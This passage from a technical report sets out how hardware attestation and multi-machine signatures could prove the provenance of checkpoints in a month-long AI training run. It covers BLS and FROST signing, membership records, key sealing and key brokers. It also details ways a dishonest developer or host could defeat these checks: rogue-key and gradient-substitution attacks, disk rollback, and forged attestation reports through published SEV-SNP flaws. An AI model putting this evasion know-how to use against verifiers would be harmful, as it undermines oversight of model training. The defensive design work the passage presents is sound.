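Federated learning software already makes similar checks. According to the *Confidential Computing* documentation for NVFlare, NVIDIA's federated learning framework, every participant checks the evidence of all the others, and the system shuts down if a confidential site fails. However, the system skips sites that don't use confidential computing. For checkpoint signing, that exception would let an unattested machine contribute to the weights, so a lead should refuse to start until it has accepted all 16 VMs.

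### A key on every machine

The job can also run without a lead, in which case every machine signs the checkpoint statement with its own attested key. Each machine receives the 16 hashes, confirms that its own is among them, recomputes the root and signs. The evidence for one checkpoint is then 16 signatures, or 1,024 bytes, and the whole run produces 737 KB of signatures.

The verifier checks all 16 CPU reports once. On AMD machines of the same generation, this takes 33 signature checks: 16 for the reports, 16 for the machines' separate VCEK certificates, and one for the intermediate key's certificate, which the machines share. The 720 statements add 16 checks each, or 11,520 in total. At a millisecond each, all the checks take under 12 seconds.

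A thief now needs 16 keys to forge a statement, but a flaw that exposes one key will probably expose the rest. All 16 VMs run the same software on the same kind of chip and have the same operator.

The 16 signatures also don't mean that 16 machines checked the same data, because each machine can confirm only the hash of its own share. If machine 7 is compromised, the other 15 will sign a root that contains its false hash. A verifier should therefore require all 16 signatures, since a missing machine may be the only one that could check its share. It could accept a missing signature only if a second machine received and hashed a copy of each share.

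This strictness does little harm during training. If a machine fails before it saves its share, the checkpoint is incomplete and there is nothing to sign. A good checkpoint goes unsigned only if a machine fails between the save and the signature.

### One signature from many keys

BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, let anyone add several signatures into one. Machine i has a private number xᵢ and the public key Pᵢ = xᵢ·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To sign a message m, it turns m into another point H(m) and computes σᵢ = xᵢ·H(m). The combined signature is the sum σ = σ₁ + … + σ₁₆, and the verifier checks that

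e(σ, G) = e(H(m), P₁ + … + P₁₆)

Here e is a pairing, a function that lets a multiplier move from one input to the other without changing the result. Both sides of the equation contain the total x₁ + … + x₁₆, so they match. On the widely used BLS12-381 curve, the combined signature can be 48 bytes, with 96-byte public keys, however many machines sign.

Adding the machines' public keys together can let one machine sign for the whole group. Suppose machine 16 waits for the others to announce their keys and then announces P₁₆ = x·G − (P₁ + … + P₁₅). The sum of all 16 keys is now x·G, so machine 16 can sign for everyone using x as the private key. It doesn't know the private key for P₁₆ itself, so the attack fails if each machine must first sign its own public key. Attested keys also prevent the attack if the approved code generates them properly, but the extra signature takes little compute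 and helps if that protection fails.

Threshold signatures spread one private key over many machines. FROST, which RFC 9591 specified in 2024, can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures this way. The group's private key x is the value f(0) of a secret polynomial f of degree t − 1, and machine i holds only the share xᵢ = f(i). Any t shares determine the polynomial, while fewer reveal nothing about x. Leaving out some details, signing works as follows:

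1. Each participating machine picks a secret random number rᵢ and publishes Rᵢ = rᵢ·G.
2. A coordinator adds these to get R and sends it to the machines with the message m.
3. Each machine computes h = hash(R, K, m), where K is the group's public key, and returns zᵢ = rᵢ + h·λᵢ·xᵢ. The factor λᵢ depends only on which machines take part.
4. The coordinator adds the results to get z. The signature is (R, z).

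In the full FROST protocol, each machine uses two random numbers tied to the message and the list of signers, which blocks an attack that runs many signing sessions at once. Unlike ordinary Ed25519, FROST needs fresh randomness from each machine for every signature. If a machine repeats rᵢ, its key share leaks by the same arithmetic that exposes an ECDSA key when a nonce is reused.

If one machine generates x and distributes the shares, that machine briefly has the whole key. Instead, each machine can generate a random polynomial, send its values to the other machines over encrypted connections, and add up the values it receives, so x never exists in one place. Each VM then needs to attest K, either in a second CPU report or in a statement signed with the key it attested at boot.

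The table compares the arrangements for the example job, with a FROST threshold of 11. The BLS row assumes that all 16 machines sign.

| Arrangement | Signature per checkpoint | Signatures for 720 checkpoints | Signature checks for the run, with CPU reports | One machine's key or share in an attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead machine | 64 bytes | 46 KB | 723 | Forges any statement if it is the lead's |
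| List of signatures | 1,024 bytes | 737 KB | 11,553 | Can't forge a full list |
| BLS | 48 bytes | 35 KB | 753 | Can't forge the combined signature |
| FROST, 11 of 16 | 64 bytes | 46 KB | 753 | Can't sign without ten more |

FROST can keep signing with only 11 of 16 machines, but the signature doesn't reveal which machines took part. Those 11 can also sign a root without any evidence about the other five machines' shares of the checkpoint, unless the signers' code requires a hash from every machine first.

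Combining signatures would save little space, since even a job on 6,250 machines with 50,000 GPUs would produce only 400 KB of separate signatures per checkpoint. FROST's main advantage is that ordinary tools can check the signature it produces. A simpler way to get this is for the lead to add the digest of the 16 signed messages from step 4 to the statement and then sign the statement. Most people then check one signature, while an auditor who distrusts the lead can ask for the messages and check that every machine reported its share.

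### The membership record

All of these arrangements need a list of the machines in the job. Otherwise, a developer could start a seventeenth VM from the approved image and have it sign in place of a machine whose result they didn't want. The VMs should agree on a membership record before training starts. It gives each machine's number and public key, a digest of its CPU report and a digest of its GPU reports. If the number takes two bytes, each entry takes 98 bytes and all 16 take 1,568.

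Every VM checks the other 15 machines' evidence, compares it with the record, finds its own entry and signs the record. If only the lead signed, a compromised lead could give different lists to different people. Each checkpoint statement then includes the digest of the signed record instead of the digest of the list of attestation reports.

Suppose machine 7 fails just after hour 412. The operator starts a replacement, which creates its own key and is numbered 17 to avoid confusion with machine 7. The remaining machines check its attestation evidence and sign a second membership record, which contains the digest of the first and takes effect from statement 413. A verifier can then reject any later statement signed with machine 7's key, even if someone else obtains the key.

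The job needs a rule for how many surviving machines must sign. Nine of 16 is a natural choice because any two groups of nine share at least two machines. If each machine is required to sign only one successor to a given record, the job can't split into two versions that both look legitimate unless at least two machines break that requirement. With fewer than nine survivors, the job has to start a new chain, which verifiers will see.

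### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

The most developed precedent is the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source software for running one service on several attested machines, or nodes, that keep copies of the same ledger. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses Intel SGX, and Microsoft has since added support for SEV-SNP. Each node has its own signing key, which never leaves the node's protected memory. All trusted nodes also share a service key, so users see the same identity whichever node answers them.

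The node key uses the same binding as the checkpoint signing key. In Azure confidential ledger, a product built on CCF, the quote's report data contains the hash of the node's public key, according to Microsoft's *Establish trust on Azure confidential ledger*. Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service* describes how a node joins a service that is already open to users:

1. The new node creates its key pair and opens an encrypted connection to an existing node, which it recognises by the service's certificate.
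2. It sends a request that includes its quote.
3. The existing node checks the quote and confirms that the code is an approved version, then marks the newcomer "pending".
4. The consortium, the group of organisations that governs the service, votes on whether to trust it.
5. If the vote succeeds, the node receives the service's private key and the secrets that decrypt the ledger.

On SEV-SNP, approval can also depend on HOST_DATA, where Azure's container service puts the hash of the container policy. Microsoft explains that the consortium has to pass a proposal before the approved values can change. A training job could use a similar process by giving an outside auditor a vote on replacement machines.

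CCF keeps its membership record in the ledger. According to Microsoft's *Built-in Maps*, the record stores each node's public key, its quote, the certificates that support the quote, and a status of pending, trusted or retired. The node's name is the SHA-256 digest of its public key. A verifier can therefore find the hardware evidence for any signing node in the same ledger as the data that node signed.

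The ledger's entries form a Merkle tree, and one elected node, the primary, regularly signs the root with its node key. By default, it signs after 5,000 transactions or one second, according to Microsoft's *Configuration*. The signed record contains the root, the sequence number and the node's name and certificate. Microsoft's *Merkle Tree* describes how an auditor hashes the ledger's entries from the beginning, compares the result with each signed root, and checks the signature against the key in the membership record.

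CCF uses a lead machine, called the primary, but it doesn't treat the primary's signature as final. A primary might sign a root and crash before any other node has a copy, and its successor could then write something different in the same position. CCF therefore counts an entry as committed only when a majority of nodes has stored both the entry and a signed root that covers it. Each entry also includes a cryptographic commitment to a hidden value derived from the ledger's secrets. Nodes reveal this value only after the entry is committed, and a receipt for the entry doesn't verify without it, as Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions* describes.

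Checkpoint signing has the same problem. If the lead signs statement 412 and crashes, a new lead might save again and sign a different statement 412. The lead should therefore send the statement to the other VMs first and publish its signature only after nine of the 16 VMs, including itself, have stored the statement.

A CCF service with 16 nodes would survive seven failures. A crashed node can't resume from its disk, because the host might have restored an older copy. It has to rejoin with a new key, and changing the membership requires a majority of both the old and the new group. If a majority fails at once, the consortium can rebuild the service from a surviving ledger, but some committed entries may be lost, and the new service gets a new identity so that users notice the change.

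CCF is a weaker precedent for handling compromised nodes than for handling failed ones. Howard and colleagues assume that a node is trustworthy once its attestation passes. A compromised primary could sign a false root, and any compromised node could leak the shared service key. CCF's nodes also all store the same ledger, so a majority confirms copies of the same data, whereas each training machine has a different part of the checkpoint.

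A developer may be able to use an existing ledger instead of building one. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes a Microsoft service that stores signed claims on a CCF ledger whose three nodes are designed to run on SEV-SNP. A similar ledger could hold the digests of checkpoint statements. Anyone can check its receipts offline, and IETF's *COSE Receipts with CCF* (2025) contains a draft of a common format for them.

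### Protecting gradients in transit

None of these signatures helps if someone can alter the traffic that determines the weights. Suppose each machine trains on different data and the job averages their gradients:

g = (g₁ + … + g₁₆) / 16

An attacker who can read the first 15 values and replace the last one can make the average equal any target u by substituting 16·u − (g₁ + … + g₁₅). The VMs then apply the false update correctly, hash their actual weights, and sign. The developer often controls the network, so a verifier has to treat this as a realistic way to cheat.

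The machines can prevent the host from tampering with the messages between them by encrypting and authenticating every message. Each message also needs a counter so that the host can't replay an old gradient in a later step. The encryption keys should belong to machines in the membership record. For example, WireGuard, a common program for encrypted tunnels, identifies each machine by a public key, which the record could list beside the signing key. The measured code must also refuse to train over any other connection.

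Encrypted links don't protect against a compromised machine inside the job, which can send a false gradient over a valid link. Only recomputing a sample of the gradients would expose it.

### Hardware support from H100 to Vera Rubin

Inside a machine, the H100's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. The mode also works only on air-cooled eight-GPU systems and supports only NVIDIA's own communication library, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

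Blackwell closed this gap. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt the link at close to its full speed.

Independent measurements show that confidential computing noticeably slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on eight B200s with and without protection. With protection, a dense model with 41 billion parameters took 13% longer per step and a mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer. They attribute these slowdowns entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. With 8-bit arithmetic, the dense model took 24% longer. The rate of summing data across GPUs fell from 185 to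 156 GB per second, which they call a 10% loss, but the figures imply 16%. For the example job, a slowdown of 10% to 13% would add three or four days to the month. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

Large jobs normally move data between machines with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that GPU confidential mode blocks it, so data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. They didn't measure the slowdown across machines, but they found that the encrypted path between one GPU and its CPU carried about 10 GB per second in one comparison and about 3.5 GB per second in another.

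As a rough estimate, if every machine in the example job needs the full 70-billion-parameter model at each step, it must send and receive about 260 GB of weights and gradients per step (2 × 140 GB × 15/16). With the traffic spread over eight GPUs, sending alone takes 3.3 seconds of a 10-second step at the unprotected speed of 10 GB per second each, and 9.4 seconds at the protected speed of 3.5 GB per second. Some of the transfer can overlap with computation, and other ways of dividing the model send less, but protection could still make a job too slow.

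The detour through the CPU helps attestation because the traffic passes through the VM's own software, which can encrypt it with keys from the membership record and which the verifier can review. TDISP, an emerging standard, should eventually let a confidential VM directly control devices such as GPUs and network cards, with their traffic encrypted. That would make GPUDirect RDMA possible again, but Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for the system they tested. The evidence would then also have to cover the network card.

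NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection from eight GPUs to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says it is in full production. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink fabric. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale, but Asad and Grunseid's tests don't cover Rubin. A verifier will also need to read another kind of CPU evidence, because the Vera CPU comes from neither AMD nor Intel.

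The example job's 128 GPUs would need two racks. NVIDIA connects racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet, which the protection claimed in these descriptions doesn't cover. The company appears to be working on this. The abstract for a June talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) mentions "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC" and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, but doesn't explain how the solution works. Until such a system is available and open to review, a job that spans racks has to rely on software encryption between its VMs.

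## Restarts: sealing, releasing or replacing the key

A training run that lasts a month will probably restart at some point, because a kernel crashes, a machine breaks or the operator installs new firmware. The checkpoint signing key exists only in encrypted memory, so it disappears with the VM. The developer can seal the key, which means encrypting it so that only the same machine or the same software can recover it. An outside service can keep the key and return it after checking a fresh attestation report. Or the VM can create a new key at every boot.

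To compare the three options, suppose machine 1 is the lead in the example job and its kernel crashes 20 minutes after the save at hour 500. The job has signed statement 500, at step 180,000, and loses the 120 steps since then. Whatever happens to the key, the restarted job must check the signature on statement 500 and recompute the checkpoint root before it loads anything, because the host stored the files in the meantime.

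### Sealing on SEV-SNP

A VM on an AMD machine can request a derived key from the Secure Processor (SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY in Linux). The VM encrypts the request under the communication key for its VMPL, as it does when requesting a report. The firmware derives a 256-bit key from a root key and facts about the VM. The same inputs give the same key after a reboot, so the signer can encrypt its private key with the derived key and store the ciphertext on a disk that the host controls.

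AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists the inputs to the key that the firmware derives for a VM. The firmware always mixes in the root key, a VMPL number, HOST_DATA and the key the developer used to approve the launch, if there was one. The VM can add its launch measurement, its launch policy, the family and image IDs, a TCB version and the guest SVN (a security version number that the developer assigns to the image).

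The firmware applies the same VMPL rule to derived keys as to reports, so a kernel at VMPL2 can't get the key that a signer at VMPL0 used. If a developer puts the configuration's hash in HOST_DATA, changing the configuration also changes the derived key.

The VM can choose among three root keys. The VCEK belongs to one chip. The VLEK comes from an AMD key service rather than the chip's own secrets, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so many of a cloud provider's machines can share it. The VMRK belongs to the VM and can move with it through a migration agent.

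| Root key and optional input | Can a new image recover the sealed key? | Can the same image recover it on another machine? |
|---|---|---|
| VCEK, with the launch measurement | No | No |
| VCEK, with the guest SVN but no measurement | Yes, if the developer's key approved both images and the SVN hasn't gone down | No |
| VLEK, with the launch measurement | No | Yes, if that machine has the same VLEK |
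| VMRK, with the launch measurement | No | Yes, if the migration agent supplies the same VMRK |

When the VM requests a sealing key, it can specify a TCB version to mix in, and the firmware rejects any version above the committed one. If the signer sealed its private key under version 5 and the host has since installed and committed version 6, the signer can still request the version 5 sealing key, decrypt the private key and seal it again under version 6. The VCEK itself varies with the firmware version, so a developer who leaves the TCB version out should test whether the derived key stays the same after an update.

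Leaving the measurement out of the key derivation is a worse mistake. When Brijesh Singh of AMD proposed the Linux interface, a reviewer asked whether two VMs on one chip would get the same derived key if they mixed in nothing specific to themselves, and Singh replied that this could work. A dishonest developer could boot a different image on machine 1 with the same HOST_DATA and the same approving key, request the same derived key and decrypt the signer's private key. The inputs that the firmware always adds don't prevent this, because whoever launches the VM chooses them.

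For checkpoint signing, the sealing key has to be derived from the VM's measurement, so a new image can't unseal the old signing key. Using the guest SVN without the measurement would keep the signing key across image updates, because a newer image can request the sealing key for an older SVN, while an older image can't request the one for a newer SVN. But the developer decides which images to approve and could approve one that prints the private key. *Sealing Key Derivation*, from Islet, an open-source project for Arm's confidential VMs, accepts the same limitation for data sealed to one particular binary.

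After the crash at hour 500, machine 1 boots the same image on the same chip, and the signer recovers its sealed private key and signs statement 501. The verifier still sees one public key, one report from the start of the run and an unbroken chain. If the processor has failed and the operator moves to a spare machine, the signer can't unseal the key there, so the job needs a new key.

### Sealing on TDX

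Intel has been slower to provide an equivalent. Cocoon is a confidential computing network built on the TON blockchain, and its document *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* states that TDX 1.5 has no native sealing and that TDX 2.0 will add it through a call named TDG.MR.KEY.GET. The specification that Intel (2025) published that September has a section on sealing, but it also warns that Intel doesn't guarantee its interfaces in any future product. A developer who rents TDX machines should assume that the call is missing until a test on those machines shows otherwise.

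Cocoon's workaround uses a small SGX enclave on the same host:

1. The VM creates a temporary key pair and gets a local TDX report with the hash of the public half in the report data.
2. The host passes the report to the enclave, which checks it. Only the CPU that made a local report can verify it, so a successful check proves that the VM and the enclave share a processor.
3. The enclave computes SHA-256(s || i || t || SHA-256(name)), where s is the enclave's own sealing key, i is a hash of the VM's measurements, t is a hash of its TCB version and the name describes the key's purpose.
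4. It encrypts the result to the VM's temporary key and returns it with an SGX quote.
5. The VM checks the quote, including the enclave's measurement, and decrypts the key.

Without the last check, the host could substitute an enclave that hands out keys the host knows. A verifier who relies on a key sealed this way has to trust the enclave's code as well as the VM's.

The measurements in i include the runtime registers, so the signer must make its request at the same point in every boot. The signer also can't request the key for an older firmware version, as it could on an AMD machine. If the operator updates machine 1's firmware during the downtime after the crash, the signer gets a different key and can't open the sealed copy. Cocoon also warns that the key is permanently lost if the CPU fails.

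*Loose SEAL*, a post on the forum of the research group Flashbots, proposes a similar enclave and mentions two other ways to recover a VM's state. The VM can keep a persistent key in a TPM or fetch the state from a group of replicas. The example job already has 15 other machines that could act as replicas.

### Release by a key service

A key broker is a service that holds the key outside the training VMs and sends it to any VM that proves it runs approved code. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this for encrypted models, where the broker releases the decryption key into protected memory only after attestation succeeds. A broker could release a signing key the same way.

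After the crash, the operator can start a replacement for machine 1 on any suitable hardware. The new VM sends the broker a fresh report, receives the old private key and signs statement 501. The verifier again sees one key and a report from hour 0, but that report describes a machine that no longer holds the key. The signer should therefore request a second report that binds the same public key, so that the verifier at least sees the new chip identifier and TCB version.

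The verifier also has to trust the broker completely, because the broker has the private key and could sign anything. If the developer runs the broker on an ordinary server, this is no safer than keeping the signing key on the developer's laptop. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* puts the broker in its own confidential VM, so the broker's code can be measured too. The verifier then has to review the broker's code and the policy that lists the approved measurements. A developer who can edit that policy can approve an image that leaks the key. The broker will also restart eventually, and it will lose the key if it holds it only in memory.

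The broker may also be unable to tell which workload is requesting a key. Confidential AI runs many containers inside one confidential VM, and they all have the same launch measurement. In the example job, the web server that displays the training loss could request the checkpoint signing key and get it. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload. It couldn't take that identity from Kubernetes, the software that schedules the containers, because the company's design treats the scheduler as hostile. The architecture NVIDIA describes gives each group of containers its own small VM, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

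An IETF draft presents the invisibility of such a service as a benefit, because a workload that moves into a confidential VM gets a stable identity without its clients noticing any change. This is convenient for a web service but a drawback for checkpoint verification, where a change of machine or software is part of the history being checked.

### The Weight Custody Manifest as a release protocol

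The Weight Custody Manifest is a worked example of release. OPAQUE, the company behind TRACE, published it in September 2026 as a developer preview for model builders who want to control where their weights can run. Suppose the example job encrypts its stored checkpoints. The VM that replaces machine 1 needs the decryption key for checkpoint 500 before it can resume, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* outlines the exchange that would supply it:

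1. The VM asks the key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The VM's CPU report, and a GPU report if the policy requires one, binds three things to this particular launch: the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key.
3. The broker checks the certificate chains, the signatures, the revocation status and the freshness of the evidence.
4. If everything matches the conditions that the builder signed, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested workload can open it. After any mismatch it sends nothing.

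The report data binds the transport key to the VM, just as it binds the checkpoint signing key through its hash. An attacker who intercepts the broker's reply can't use it, because the private key that decrypts it is inside the VM that the report describes.

The builder can later withdraw access to weights, which takes effect at the next restart, when a VM has to ask for them again. A signing key is harder to withdraw because a VM that already has it can keep signing, and a signature doesn't show when the VM made it.

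The public tests cover much less than the protocol is meant to guarantee. All 91 cases pass, but they run the reference code against synthetic certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The quickstart runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Passing therefore gives some evidence that the broker's logic works, but none that a deployment can handle a real AMD certificate, a revoked chip or a GPU report from another machine. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. A developer would need to repeat the company's tests on the hardware that will do the training.

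The protocol also can't detect a key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware, as Help Net Security points out.

### Copies, rollbacks and stale reports

Any key that survives a restart can end up in two VMs. With sealing, the host can boot the approved image twice on machine 1 and give each VM a copy of the same disk. None of AMD's key-derivation inputs identifies an individual VM, so both VMs get the same derived key and both can sign a statement 501. With a broker, the host can pause the lead, obtain the key for a replacement and then resume the lead, because the broker can't distinguish a crashed VM from a paused one.

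Migration offers a third route. AMD's firmware normally stops a VM from running on the old machine once it has exported the VM's state. In a faster mode that uses a helper image inside the VM, the firmware lets the original keep running and relies on the helper to shut it down. A VM without a migration agent can also export itself if software at VMPL0 requests it, so rejecting reports that list a migration agent is not enough. A reviewer should also confirm that the code at VMPL0 never makes that request. The moved copy has a different report ID from the original, so a verifier can distinguish the two using fresh reports, but not using signatures from their shared key.

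The host can also restore an old copy of the disk. Suppose the signer keeps its latest sequence number in the sealed file, and after the crash the host restores the disk as it was at hour 400. The file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the signer resumes from statement 400 and signs a second statement numbered 401. *Loose SEAL* suggests that the danger of such replays is one reason Intel left sealing out. Cocoon says its protocol prevents replay, but this refers to old requests to the enclave. A new request returns the same key, which still decrypts the old disk.

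The other machines can catch most of this. Before the restarted signer signs anything, it fetches the latest statement from them. If each machine also stores only one statement per sequence number, the nine-machine rule prevents two copies of the lead from each getting its own statement 501 accepted. But a host that restores all 16 disks to an earlier state also rolls back the machines that vote, and then only a public log would show that the job had already passed hour 400.

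A subtler risk is that a key stays in use after the software described in its report has been replaced. Say the report identifies image M₁, the operator switches to image M₂ at hour 300, and the broker's policy accepts both. Statements 301 to 720 still trace to M₁'s report, so a verifier will attribute checkpoints that M₂ produced to M₁, even though nobody has forged anything. To avoid this error, the operator needs at least a new report for every change of software, and creating a new key at the same time takes almost no extra work.

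### A new key at every boot

If the signer creates a fresh key at each boot, there is no private key on disk to copy or restore, and none to move to a new image. The remaining problem is to show that the new key belongs to the same run as the old one.

For a planned restart, the old signer can check the new VM's attestation report and then sign a handover statement containing the new public key, the digest of that report, the run identifier, and the number and digest of its own last statement. It then erases its private key. Intel specifies a similar exchange for replacing a service VM, a helper that TDX ties to another confidential VM. The old and new helpers open a secure channel, exchange quotes and approve the change under their own policies, and the old one must authorise its successor. After the replacement, the TDX module stops the host from using the old helper. Checkpoint signing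 has no such enforcement, so the reviewer has to confirm that the old signer erases its key and refuses to sign a second handover.

A crash leaves no time for a handover. In the example, machine 1 restarts, or a spare takes its place, and the job proceeds as follows:

1. The signer creates a new key pair.
2. It checks statement 500 under the old public key and compares the stored checkpoint with the signed root.
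3. It requests a report for a record that contains the new public key, the run identifier and the digest of statement 500.
4. The surviving machines check the report and sign a new membership record that retires the old key.
5. After the next save, the signer signs statement 501 with the new key and includes the digest of statement 500.

The verifier now sees two keys and two reports, and the key changes between statements 500 and 501. If the operator updated the firmware during the downtime, the second report shows the new version, and the verifier knows which checkpoints came before the update. The extra evidence is one CPU report, eight GPU reports and a new membership record.

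The job can choose a new signer before machine 1 comes back. All 16 VMs have attested keys in the membership record, so machine 2 can become the lead while machine 1 rejoins under a new number.

A power cut that stops all 16 machines is harder to handle because it leaves no old signer and no surviving machines. The new VMs can still name statement 500 as their predecessor, but that statement is public, so anyone who boots the approved image can do the same. A dishonest developer could train to hour 510, dislike the result, shut everything down and restart from 500. Both branches would have genuine reports and valid links. A public log would expose the abandoned statements 501 to 510 if the job had recorded them as it went. An outside auditor who must approve each full restart would also catch this, if the developer can't start the approved image without that approval.

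### Which keys are worth recovering

For provenance, replacing the key after a restart is the safer default. Losing the key to an encrypted disk means losing the data, but earlier signatures can still be verified after the private signing key is gone. A verifier checks them with the public key, the signed statement and the attestation report, all of which are public and stay the same. Once the private key is gone, a thief also can't steal it.

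If the developer also encrypts the stored checkpoints, losing the decryption key after a full power cut would mean losing the whole run. That key is a good candidate for release by a broker, or for sealing with a backup held elsewhere. Someone who stole it could read the weights, which may be serious, but couldn't use it to sign a false statement about them.

Keeping one signing key through a restart makes most sense when recipients have already built a single public key into ordinary tools that can't follow a handover to a new key. Even then, the signer should request a new report after each boot, bind it to the same key and log it, so that a verifier can see how many times a VM has booted with the key and on which machines. A run with ten restarts would have eleven reports for the lead, totaling about 13 KB on AMD machines.

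## How the signing key can leak and what a thief could do with it

The chain from the weights to the chip maker can fail in two places. If the checkpoint signing key leaks, a thief can sign false statements for one run. If someone extracts a vendor attestation key, or gets a processor to sign a false report, they can present any key as attested, including one generated on a laptop.

### What each loss breaks

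A thief who copies the lead machine's key during the example job can sign statements about another model long afterwards, and those statements will trace back to a genuine report. But the damage is limited to that run, because the record in the report data contains the run identifier.

Someone who can forge attestation reports doesn't need a training run. They can create a key, forge a report with the approved launch measurement, VMPL0 and the key's hash, and sign 720 linked statements in under a second. If the verifier also requires GPU evidence, a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere may be enough, as Chuang and colleagues' TEE.fail attack showed.

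| | Checkpoint signing key leaks | Someone can forge reports |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can invent | Statements in one run | Whole runs, with any key and any launch measurement |
| Whom it harms | People who rely on that run | Everyone who accepts reports from that chip, or from every chip with the same flaw |
| When earlier statements are still good | If a public log recorded them before the theft | If a public log recorded them and their report before anyone could forge one |
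| Who can repair it | The developer, with a new key | The chip maker, or verifiers who stop accepting the chip |

Neither loss alters existing signatures, but a verifier who has only the files can't tell an old signature from one a thief made later. A public log entry made before the theft shows that a signature is genuine, but the date of a theft is usually unknown. A hardware flaw is present from the day the chip ships, and whoever finds it first may not publish it.

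A log helps less when the thief is the developer. A developer who extracts the key in the first hour can log false statements on schedule for the rest of the month, and the log then only stops the developer from changing those statements later.

### Faults in the signer and its libraries

An ordinary software bug can leak a key. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL library let anyone who could connect to a server read parts of its memory, which sometimes contained private keys. A signer that runs apart from the training code and accepts only a few kinds of request is less exposed, but a bug in it would affect every run that used the same image.

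Correct code can also leak a key if the hardware causes it to make a mistake. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that a host could corrupt the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's temporary data, inside an SEV-SNP VM. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the attack could recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature and run code in the VM's kernel. The attacker needs privileged control of the host and a thread running on the same processor core as the VM. The flaw affects AMD's EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server processors, and AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.

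AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. Both ratings assume no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a recovered private key. A verifier who demands fixes only for flaws rated "high" would have ignored this one.

The signer should check each signature against its own public key before publishing it, so that a faulty one never leaves the VM. Errors during signing can expose Ed25519 keys as well as RSA keys, so the check applies to both. It takes little compute at one signature an hour. It doesn't help against an attacker who already runs code in the signer.

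### Debug modes and processor firmware

Forbidding debugging in the launch policy isn't always enough, because researchers at ETH Zurich found ways for a host to turn on debugging in a VM that is already running. The verifier's copy of the report still shows the original policy, so the verifier can't detect the change from it.

One of these attacks is Fabricked, which the group disclosed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it needs only software, worked every time, gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory, and could forge attestation reports. It therefore causes both kinds of loss. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), broke SEV-SNP on every processor generation that supports it, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. Both attacks corrupt the table that records which VM owns each page of memory.

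AMD released the fix for Fabricked to server makers in November and December 2025, before the disclosure. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum SEV firmware version that a verifier should find in the report's TCB version. The minimum is 28 for the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series, 5 for the 9005 series, and 29 for the 7003 series, which also requires a flag showing that the fix is active.

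The fix didn't end this kind of attack. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and modify a VM's memory or forge valid reports. The attacker also needs control of the server's BIOS, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD lists SEV firmware to address the attack dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. In the meantime, a verifier who requires the fix may reject honest developers who can't get it yet, while a verifier who doesn't require it may accept a forged report.

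Minimum versions work because AMD's attestation key changes with the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain the derivation. Simplified to one layer of firmware, the chip starts from a secret root seed s₂₅₅ and computes

sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ)

down to the installed version n, from which it derives the key. Someone who breaks version 27 obtains s₂₇ and can compute the seeds for older versions, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s₂₈. A host with outdated firmware therefore can't sign a report that claims the new version.

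This protection depends on the root seed staying secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7003 processor ("Milan", the first generation with SEV-SNP). Their attack requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can do remotely. With the root seed, an attacker can compute the key for every version and forge reports claiming any version, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

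AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from an older flaw that it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the first stage isn't possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. This doesn't solve the problem for attestation, because Shen and Qin's attacker chooses which firmware the machine loads. A machine's owner can load an old version, take the seed and then forge reports that claim the latest version, so requiring a minimum version doesn't exclude the forged reports. A cautious verifier should refuse Milan processors unless someone it trusts controls the machines.

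Most of these findings concern AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safer. Researchers haven't studied the internal connections in other makers' chips as closely, so it's unknown whether they have similar weaknesses.

### Side channels against signature code

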